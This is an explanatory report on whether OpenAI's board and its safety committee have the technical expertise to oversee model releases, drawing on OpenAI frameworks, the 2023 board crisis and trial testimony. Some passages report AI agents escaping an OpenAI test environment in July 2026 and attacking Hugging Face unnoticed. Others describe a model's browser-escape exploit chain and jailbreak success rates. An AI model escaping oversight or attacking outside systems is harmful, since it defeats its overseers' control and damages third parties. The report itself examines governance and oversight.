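# Technical AI and safety expertise on the boards of frontier AI developers

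## What must the board of an AI developer judge, and what counts as expertise?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each has a board of directors that oversees the executives and has final responsibility for the company. Much of the board's work is ordinary corporate business, such as budgets, large contracts and executive pay. But it also oversees decisions about whether a new model is safe enough to release, which depend on technical claims about what the model can do and how dangerous it is. Directors come from many professions, and it is an open question whether they can judge such claims without deep knowledge of machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

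### Boards, directors and committees

The chief executive officer (CEO) and other executives, not the board, run the company. They hire staff, train models, sign contracts and set release dates. The board appoints and can dismiss the CEO, approves the largest decisions and checks how the executives handle risk. Directors typically meet a handful of times a year and work mostly from papers prepared by the executives they oversee.

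Every voting member of the board is a director. Some directors are also executives of the company, often including the CEO. An independent director is not an employee or manager of the company and has no material tie to it, such as a large supply contract. A board observer may attend meetings and see the board's papers but has no vote and does not owe the company a director's legal duties.

Boards hand detailed work to committees, usually made up of a few directors who report back to the rest, so committee membership matters a good deal. When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the members included the CEO, Sam Altman, and, as CIO Dive reported, the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. The committee had plenty of expertise but little independence from management. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update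 on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent committee of four directors, none of them an OpenAI executive. The SSC now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

### One release, from test results to the board

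Developers do not all handle releases the same way. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared their published policies and found that each is distinct, though they share elements such as commitments to internal and external oversight. The procedure described next is OpenAI's, not a template for the industry.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route that has no precedent.

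OpenAI first runs automated tests on the model. For each test, staff set in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might mean experts trying to misuse the model or a study in a biology laboratory. The group also approves the threat models, the accounts of how harm could come about, on which the tests depend. The board has no part in either step.

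For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The advisory group then recommends release or asks for more testing or stronger protection. Its recommendation goes to the CEO or the CEO's designee, who makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

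The board becomes involved only at this point. The SSC gets "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI had already said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a launch until management had dealt with safety concerns. So the board reviews routinely but decides only when it intervenes. Neither document requires the board's approval for a release, so the release goes ahead if the directors do nothing.

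The board's authority over the rules themselves is less clear. In 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC would approve an integrated framework with success criteria for launches. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, however, proposed changes to that document go through the advisory group to management. OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet Californian and European Union law. Under this document, management presents material changes to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. For EU purposes, it assigns risk oversight to a different board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited.

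The board may also hear nothing about some models. Minor updates and smaller copies of existing models generally fall outside the *Preparedness Framework* unless their capabilities rise unexpectedly, and the advisory group settles doubtful cases. Nobody has to tell the board about a model the group has ruled out of scope, although the SSC could ask.

The gap is more serious when management itself does not know what is happening. In July 2026, AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks on its own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs in the preceding weeks and, by its own account, learned that it had lost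 control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. An OpenAI spokesman replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. But if the complaint is right about the timing, then however expert the directors were, management could not have warned them while the attack was going on.

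In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (research, internal use by employees, external release), with a safety review before a model advances to the next. The resulting judgements "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC, wording that leaves open how often either happens.

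### Three kinds of claim

The papers that reach directors along this path contain claims of different kinds, and it takes different knowledge to check them. Three invented sentences show the difference:

- Capability claim, about what the model can do: "The model broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks without human help."
- Safeguard claim, about whether the protections work: "Our filters stopped 970 of 1,000 attempts by hired testers to obtain attack code."
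- Risk claim, about how likely and how severe the harm is, given the model's capabilities and safeguards: "Public release adds less than one chance in a thousand per year of an attack that closes a region's hospitals."

The risk claim depends on the claims about capability and safeguards, but also on who would want to attack hospitals, how well the hospitals defend themselves, and what other tools the attackers already have. Testing the model cannot establish these facts, so the risk claim could be badly wrong even if the other two claims are correct.

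OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how much judgement a release requires. On August 7, 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. The conclusion rested on several kinds of evidence rather than a single number. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so staff built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also ran the model against a hardened browser, and it produced a chain of attacks that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Both of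 OpenAI's frameworks treat one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The safeguard claims need just as much care. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 percent. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once in about three cases out of five (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). This calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further layers behind the refusals, including automated classifiers and later detection of abuse. It still shows why a director would want to know what the refusal percentage counts.

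OpenAI claimed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but gave no probability. The meaning of "severe" also depends on the document. The *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A director who had read only one document could misjudge what management was promising.

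The *Preparedness Framework* also called for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer, strengthened its protections and concluded that they were good enough. It released the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). *Path to Astra* does not mention the board or the SSC, so it is unclear whether they reviewed the decision. Directors would have needed a view on all three kinds of claim to overrule it.

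Management could make the board's task easier by setting out how the claims fit together. Other dangerous industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument about risk with evidence for each step. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

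### Kinds of expertise

Machine-learning expertise is knowledge gained by researching or building systems that learn from data. Safety expertise is knowledge of how AI systems fail, how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to check safeguards. Adjacent expertise is technical or risk knowledge from another field, such as cybersecurity, software, physics or drug approval. OpenAI allows for adjacent expertise, since the outside specialists whom its advisory group may consult "may not necessarily be AI experts".

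No one kind of person has all of these. The SSC that OpenAI announced in 2024 consisted of a machine-learning professor, a software founder, a retired general and a corporate lawyer. The following cases involve some similar occupations, but they describe general types, not the committee's members.

A software founder who has never trained a model has adjacent expertise. Founders know how products ship under deadline pressure and how faults slip through. They could question the Astra team closely about access controls, though they might not notice contamination, because ordinary software does not do well on a test by having been trained on the answers. A machine-learning professor would probably think of contamination at once. But a professor who has never run a dangerous-capability test has machine-learning expertise without safety expertise, and may not know how hard testers must try to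 get help with a weapon before their failure is evidence that the model cannot give it.

A general who has commanded cyber operations has a sense, which the other two lack, of what a working attack on a hardened browser is worth, who would use it and how defenders would respond. That bears directly on the risk claim, but it helps little in judging whether a model that behaved well in a test will behave well in use. The general's expertise also counts as adjacent, although it is very different from the founder's, and this breadth is one weakness of the category.

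AI policy researchers are the hardest case because their job title is a poor guide to their expertise, so they have to be judged by the content of their work. A researcher who has spent years studying how evaluations fail and what developers' safeguards leave out has safety expertise, even without having built anything. Experience with export controls or draft legislation is useful on a board, but it doesn't amount to knowledge of how models fail.

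From here on, the classification of directors follows these rules:

| Kind of expertise | What counts as evidence | What does not count on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Published research on learning systems, or a record of building them | Running or investing in a company that uses AI |
| Safety | Work on AI failures, dangerous-capability tests or the checking of safeguards | Machine-learning research on other subjects, or public statements about AI risk |
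| Adjacent | Substantial technical or risk work in another field | A seat on a technology company's board |

One person can have more than one kind of expertise. A director who has none of these kinds, and whose career has been in finance, law or general management, counts here as having no technical expertise. This classification doesn't measure the director's value to the board. It also doesn't measure independence, since an expert may or may not be independent.

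This scheme classifies directors by the credentials in their biographies, which don't show how well they understand the material they oversee. A lawyer who has spent a year learning to read a Safeguards Report may understand it better than a professor who skims it. The scheme also counts someone who did research on learning systems twenty years ago, though the systems have changed greatly since then. Companies write most directors' biographies themselves, so an omission is weak evidence that a director lacks knowledge. The classification can show what expertise a board had available, but establishing whether the directors used it requires other evidence, which is often not public.

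### Two intuitions about oversight

Many people think overseers must understand what they oversee, and OpenAI's procedure lends some support to that view. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group, makes the release decision, and briefs the committee. A director who cannot follow the test evidence must rely mostly on management's account of it, while one who has run such tests might notice that one is missing.

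The opposite intuition is that a board's job is to choose experts and question them. No director is likely to master virology, browser security and machine learning, so every director will be a layperson on some part of the board's papers. A lawyer who asks who tried to break the safeguards and what they did not have time to try, then hires an outsider to check the answer, may protect the public better than a scientist who is a friend of the people presenting. Much of the disagreement is about whether a layperson can tell a sound answer from a confident wrong one.

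## Who on OpenAI's board understood the technology before November 2023?

In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board included people who had built models and laypeople who had to question them. Three of its six directors ran the company and three came from outside. On November 17 the outsiders and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, removed Sam Altman as CEO, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

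Several of the people involved in the events of November 2023 have since testified under oath about what they knew and how they found out. Their testimony can be used to check whether those events happened because directors did not understand the technology.

### The six directors

Under the rules set out above, the six directors divide as follows:

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Expertise |
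|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Machine learning; safety, though recent |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | Machine learning, as an engineer; adjacent (software) |
| Sam Altman | CEO | Adjacent (software) |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director; CEO of Quora | Adjacent (software) |
| Helen Toner | Outside director; AI policy researcher | Safety |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director; technology entrepreneur | Adjacent (robotics) |

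Sutskever clearly understood the technology. He wrote his doctoral thesis on training neural networks and helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to adopt them. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike began leading a team looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. That counts as safety expertise, though by November he had been doing the job for only a few months.

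Brockman came to AI from Stripe, a payments company, where he was chief technology officer (CTO). He has no degree, but the rules also count experience building AI systems. He is listed first on the 2016 paper on OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training and comparing learning programs, and he worked as an engineer on later OpenAI systems.

Altman has no comparable record. He left Stanford without a degree, founded a location-sharing app and ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He must have learned a great deal while leading OpenAI, but running an AI company does not count as evidence of machine-learning expertise, for him or for an outsider. Only two of the three executives therefore had research experience, so the common description of this board, in which the executives had it and the outside directors did not, is too broad.

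None of the outside directors understood the technology. D'Angelo had been CTO of Facebook before he co-founded Quora, a question-and-answer site. Quora's chatbot service, Poe, ran on models that other companies had trained. McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, had co-founded a company in robotics, a related field. Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, described her as a tech entrepreneur and AI educator.

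Toner is an AI policy researcher, a job title that doesn't show whether someone has technical or safety expertise. She studied chemical engineering and then security, and worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Her publications there include *AI Accidents* (2021), written with Zachary Arnold, and a series of introductions to AI safety, written with the machine-learning researcher Tim Rudner, covering topics such as why systems fail on unfamiliar inputs. This work counts as safety expertise because it is about AI failures, but it isn't the same as having trained a model or run a dangerous-capability test.

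The classification may understate the outsiders' expertise a little. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, evidently thought the old board had some safety experience. She told the court in 2026 that she had worried because the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left.

The bigger difficulty was that the board's machine-learning experts, Sutskever and Brockman, both worked under Altman. If the outside directors wanted an expert opinion from within the board on something management had told them, they had to ask a member of management.

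### The directors who had already left

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, six of them from outside the company. The three who left during the year were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, an investor in AI companies who had moved into management at firms run by Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer with a background in computer science and cybersecurity. None of the three had done machine-learning research, though Hoffman and Hurd had expertise in related fields, and Zilis perhaps did too.

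Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the board from 2017 to 2021, ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million. He funded a good deal of research on AI risk but didn't do it himself. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was a director until 2018. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), jurors heard that he lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. The lack of technical expertise among outside directors therefore predated the 2023 board.

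The three outside directors who left in 2023 took business and security experience with them, but their departures had a larger effect on the board's voting. Before they left, the six outsiders on the nine-member board could form a five-vote majority on their own. The three who remained on a six-member board needed an executive's vote to reach a majority of four, and the board's one research scientist ended up with the deciding vote.

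### The source of the testimony

Most of the sworn evidence comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Musk now runs a competing AI developer. At the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, the jury watched parts of recorded depositions by Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO.

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether the witnesses were right about Altman. Their testimony is stronger evidence than an interview because they risked prosecution for lying, but it is still one side's account of a bitter quarrel, and the jury saw only segments of it.

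### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath two years later, and Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that she described a board that was routinely left uninformed. Lopatto (2026), who live-blogged the trial, wrote that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

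Zilis, still a director at the time, gave similar evidence. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her word alone would not carry much weight, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such connection to him.

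"The board" in these statements must mean the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and were running the company that launched ChatGPT. Every director with machine-learning expertise presumably knew about ChatGPT before the public did.

A machine-learning professor in one of the outside board seats would have received the same papers as Toner, which contained nothing about ChatGPT. A well-connected researcher might have heard about it from friends at the company, but only by luck. A rule requiring management to tell the board before any public launch would have worked better, and a lawyer with no technical expertise could have drafted it.

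Expertise would have mattered more at the next step, judging whether the launch was important enough to report. Bret Taylor, a former software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board after the crisis and replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in May 2024. They rejected the former directors' account in general, and argued that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project using GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

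This is a fair point, and few people foresaw what ChatGPT would become. It is also a technical argument that a layperson might accept too readily. The underlying model was not new, but OpenAI had trained it further to hold conversations and was offering it free to anyone with an account. Both changes affect who uses a model and for what. A director with machine-learning or safety expertise would have been well placed to ask about these changes if told about the launch.

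### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, that reviewed models before release. It was not a board of directors. Three disputes concern what Altman or his colleagues said, or failed to say, about its approval.

The first two took place around the winter of 2022, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4. Keach Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, described them in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025). As the directors considered three contentious additions to GPT-4, Altman told them the safety board had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

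She caught the discrepancy because she asked for a document instead of taking the CEO's word, and because there was a record to check. She did not need to know how GPT-4 worked to do this, and an accountant could have done the same.

An expert might also have asked whether the one approval was worth anything, but Toner had doubts about that too. In her deposition, as Lopatto summarised it, she compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the methods were slapdash, even a complete set of approvals would have given little assurance. A director who had run such tests might have seen more than Toner did, such as which tests were missing. But the public accounts focus on whether reviews took place and contain little about what the reviewers did, so it is hard to say how much more there was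 to see.

The second dispute concerned India, where Microsoft had begun testing GPT-4 before its release and without the safety board's approval. Hagey reported that the outside directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting, during which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. A director who had deployed models before might have thought to ask whether any partner already had access. That experience would have been only a small advantage, because the board would still have depended on the same executives for a truthful answer.

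Murati's testimony concerns the third dispute. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati testified that this was untrue. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer whose account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the safety board anyway.

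Murati's account does not fully match the one that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put to another witness. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an upgraded GPT-4, without a safety review, and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Hagey also identified GPT-4 Turbo as the model in Murati's story. If that is correct, then by Murati's account she prevented the review from being skipped, despite the false statement.

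Murati's experience suggests that expertise might not have protected the board. According to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*, she managed the engineering, research, product and safety teams, so she knew the models far better than any outside director could have. That knowledge didn't help her see that the statement was false, because it was about what the lawyers had decided. She checked it by asking a lawyer.

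Molo's witness was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour to testify on how nonprofits are run. Schizer said that if Molo's facts were correct, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. A lawyer for Microsoft then tried to discredit him by arguing that he knew nothing about AI. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

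He was right in this case. A director can insist that management follow its own review procedure, and tell the truth about it, without understanding the tests. But a director does need to understand them to judge whether the procedure is good or whether a model that has passed it is safe.

### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

The outside directors eventually got a great deal of information from two technical people inside the company. Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began partly when Sutskever approached her and confided his concerns. He then wrote the directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed this at the trial. He had spent months collecting the evidence,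 according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that she had supplied the screenshots in it. He also acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand knowledge for some of his claims and had not checked them with everyone concerned. He was one of the most accomplished machine-learning researchers in the world, but the memo was about how people had behaved, and there he depended on a colleague's word as much as anyone else would. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the material Sutskever helped to compile also accused Altman of misinforming managers and directors about safety. That charge is more serious, but it is still about candour and does not require a finding that a particular model was dangerous.

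Sutskever took his worries to Toner, a policy researcher. He might have raised them earlier with an outside director who was a respected scientist, since researchers talk to each other, but nothing in Toner's account suggests that he had been waiting for someone with a stronger technical background.

Murati and the directors understood her complaints about Altman differently. "My issues with Sam were very much around management," she said in testimony quoted in Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'*. Her screenshots had helped make the case against him, but she wanted him to stay as CEO and did not think the case justified his removal. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and blamed the way they handled the removal for "complete and utter chaos". A board with more management experience might have asked her whether her complaints justified removing him before it acted.

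### The reply from OpenAI and Altman

After the crisis, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust between him and the previous board. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the previous board had acted within its authority, but in a hurry and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

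Taylor and Summers relied on this finding in *The Economist*, adding that the reviewers had conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is relevant, though a CEO has good reason to be open with a new board after the last one dismissed him for not being candid.

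WilmerHale's finding covers only why the directors acted, not whether they received accurate information about safety. Toner agreed that there was no single cause. She testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and McCauley listed much the same complaints, along with the concerns that senior executives had brought to the board. WilmerHale's wording would also fit a director who objected to false statements about safety reviews but did not believe that any product was unsafe. Outsiders cannot test the finding further because OpenAI released only a summary and WilmerHale produced no written report for the public.

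Altman denies that he was dishonest, and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo confronted him with the former directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said that he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya. The directors' examples are more detailed than his general denial, and more than one person has supported part of the accounts about ChatGPT and the legal department. But both sides had a personal stake, since Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were defending their decision to remove Altman, and he wanted to keep his position at the company.

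### Knowledge, information and experience

If the former directors' account is broadly right, the outside directors mainly lacked information, not knowledge of machine learning. They had no warning about ChatGPT, and nobody at the meeting mentioned the test in India. McCauley also said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If Altman, Taylor and Summers are right instead, the directors had no serious lack of either knowledge or information, and Altman did not deserve to lose their confidence.

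Executives may tell a board less when they think its members will not understand, and they may find it harder to brush off a director whose scientific work they admire. This is a plausible argument for expertise, but Toner came to believe the board was kept in the dark because Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him, and a scientist would have faced the same reluctance. Admiration also counted for little in the crisis, when the staff overwhelmingly sided with Altman even though Sutskever had as much scientific standing as anyone at OpenAI.

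The directors lacked experience in running a board. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that the removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". WilmerHale's criticism of the board's haste and Murati's criticism of its process both support him. Someone who had dismissed a chief executive before might have verified the screenshots, prepared the staff and investors, and asked Murati where she stood, which a machine-learning professor would not necessarily have thought to do.

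The clearest example of missing technical knowledge in the testimony is the board's review of a large contract to buy energy from Helion, a fusion company that had not yet shown it could produce power at scale. This time, Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interests in the company and did not vote. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported that Zilis still found the proposal a "major bet on a speculative technology" and recalled a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. She had the proposal in front of her but little besides instinct to judge it by, and a physicist could have helped the board assess it.

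The AI episodes in the November 2023 crisis concerned whether a launch had happened, whether a panel had approved a feature, and what a lawyer had said. A layperson can check all of these given honest answers or access to the records. None of the episodes involved a test result that the outside directors had seen and misinterpreted, so the crisis is poor evidence about whether they could have interpreted one correctly.

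## How has OpenAI's board changed since, and what has its safety committee done?

The board that took over after the crisis is a better test of technical oversight than the one it replaced, because a machine-learning professor has chaired its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) since September 2024. But the committee works in private, so outsiders know about it mostly from company announcements, two agreements with state attorneys general, and the professor's testimony at the Musk trial.

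### Arrivals and departures

Sutskever, Brockman, Toner and McCauley left the board in November 2023, and only D'Angelo kept his seat throughout. The table shows who has joined or left since then, with each person's expertise under the rules set out earlier. The last column shows where the current directors had a vote in December 2026.

| Director | Joined | Left | Expertise | Votes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
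| Adam D'Angelo | Before the crisis | | Adjacent (software) | Both boards |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | | Adjacent (software) | Both boards |
| Larry Summers | November 2023 | November 2025 | None (economics) | |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | | Adjacent (drug development) | Both boards |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | | None (law) | Both boards |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 | By September 2026 | Adjacent (software products) | |
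| Sam Altman (CEO) | March 2024, returning | | Adjacent (software) | Both boards |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | | Adjacent (cybersecurity) | Both boards |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | | Machine learning; safety | Foundation only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | | None (investment) | Both boards |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | | None (banking) | Both boards |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | | Adjacent (financial risk) | Both boards |
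| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | | Machine learning; safety | Foundation only |

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, listed ten OpenAI directors at the start of September 2026. Christiano brought the total to eleven, which matches the count in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from late October. No later change seems to have become public by early December.

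A few of the classifications are close calls. Vince counts as having adjacent expertise because he was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. Vélez trained as an engineer and founded a digital bank, so someone else might reasonably group him with the software founders. But most of his earlier career was in investment.

The first appointments dealt with the old board's inexperience. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board, Summers had run the US Treasury, Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, and Seligman had been Sony's general counsel. None of them added knowledge of machine learning. The board that dismissed Altman had included two people who had built learning systems, but its successor had none from November 2023 to August 2024. No outside director in that period was a machine-learning researcher, and neither was Altman, the only executive on the board. Meanwhile, OpenAI released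 GPT-4o and began training its next frontier model. As in 2023, a director who wanted an expert opinion had to ask an employee, but the employees who could give one no longer sat on the board.

Kolter's arrival ended the gap. He directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that he began studying AI as an undergraduate in the early 2000s. He also co-wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which described an automated way to make chatbots give answers that their developers had trained them to refuse. This research on AI failures gives him safety expertise as well. He appears to be OpenAI's first outside director with a research record in machine learning.

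The next vacancies went to people with business backgrounds. On July 21, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Vince would chair the audit committee as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. A company going public needs directors who can read accounts, but neither man could have helped much with the incident OpenAI disclosed on the day of the announcement, in which its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

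Christiano joined the board on September 9, and his record of safety work is probably the strongest of any outsider who has sat on it. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, although he thinks the industry as a whole is not on course to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably small.

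According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is a director of the Foundation, a member of its SSC and a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's announcement is the better authority.

Both of the board's machine-learning experts therefore vote only at the Foundation. The PBC, which trains and sells the models, has nine voting directors, and none meets this report's criteria for machine-learning or safety expertise. This is partly because OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to keep the SSC's chair and at least one other Foundation director off the PBC's board, a rule meant to make oversight independent. The effect may be small in practice, because all nine PBC directors also sit on the Foundation's board with Kolter and Christiano. The two can also speak at PBC meetings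 if the other directors let them, but they cannot vote there on matters such as a budget for safety research.

### How the committee became independent

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on May 28, 2024, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and five employees as members. Nakasone joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

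None of the directors on this first committee had machine-learning expertise. A director who doubted management's account of a model would have relied on management's experts to say, in front of their boss, whether the doubt was justified.

Altman and the employees left the committee that September, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". This left unclear whether the committee's four members could stop a launch if the other directors disagreed.

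The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's role clearer a year later. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a PBC, and both officials had power to challenge the plan because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object on conditions that included several about the SSC. The conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in summary, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The SSC must remain a committee of the nonprofit, with these powers:

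- It oversees and reviews safety and security "processes and practices" at the Foundation and the companies it controls, for both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the PBC.
- It can require protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
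- Its chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He receives all the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety and security.

On safety and security matters, members of the SSC and the PBC's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, such as the cost of a delay, which an ordinary company's directors would have to consider.

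### How far the powers reach

The approval right is the hardest of these to interpret. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a release goes ahead unless the directors intervene, whereas an approval right would normally mean that they must agree first. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", which suggests the committee was already signing off on releases in 2025, whatever the framework required. O'Brien reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. OpenAI has to give the contract to California's attorney general, but no public copy is known.

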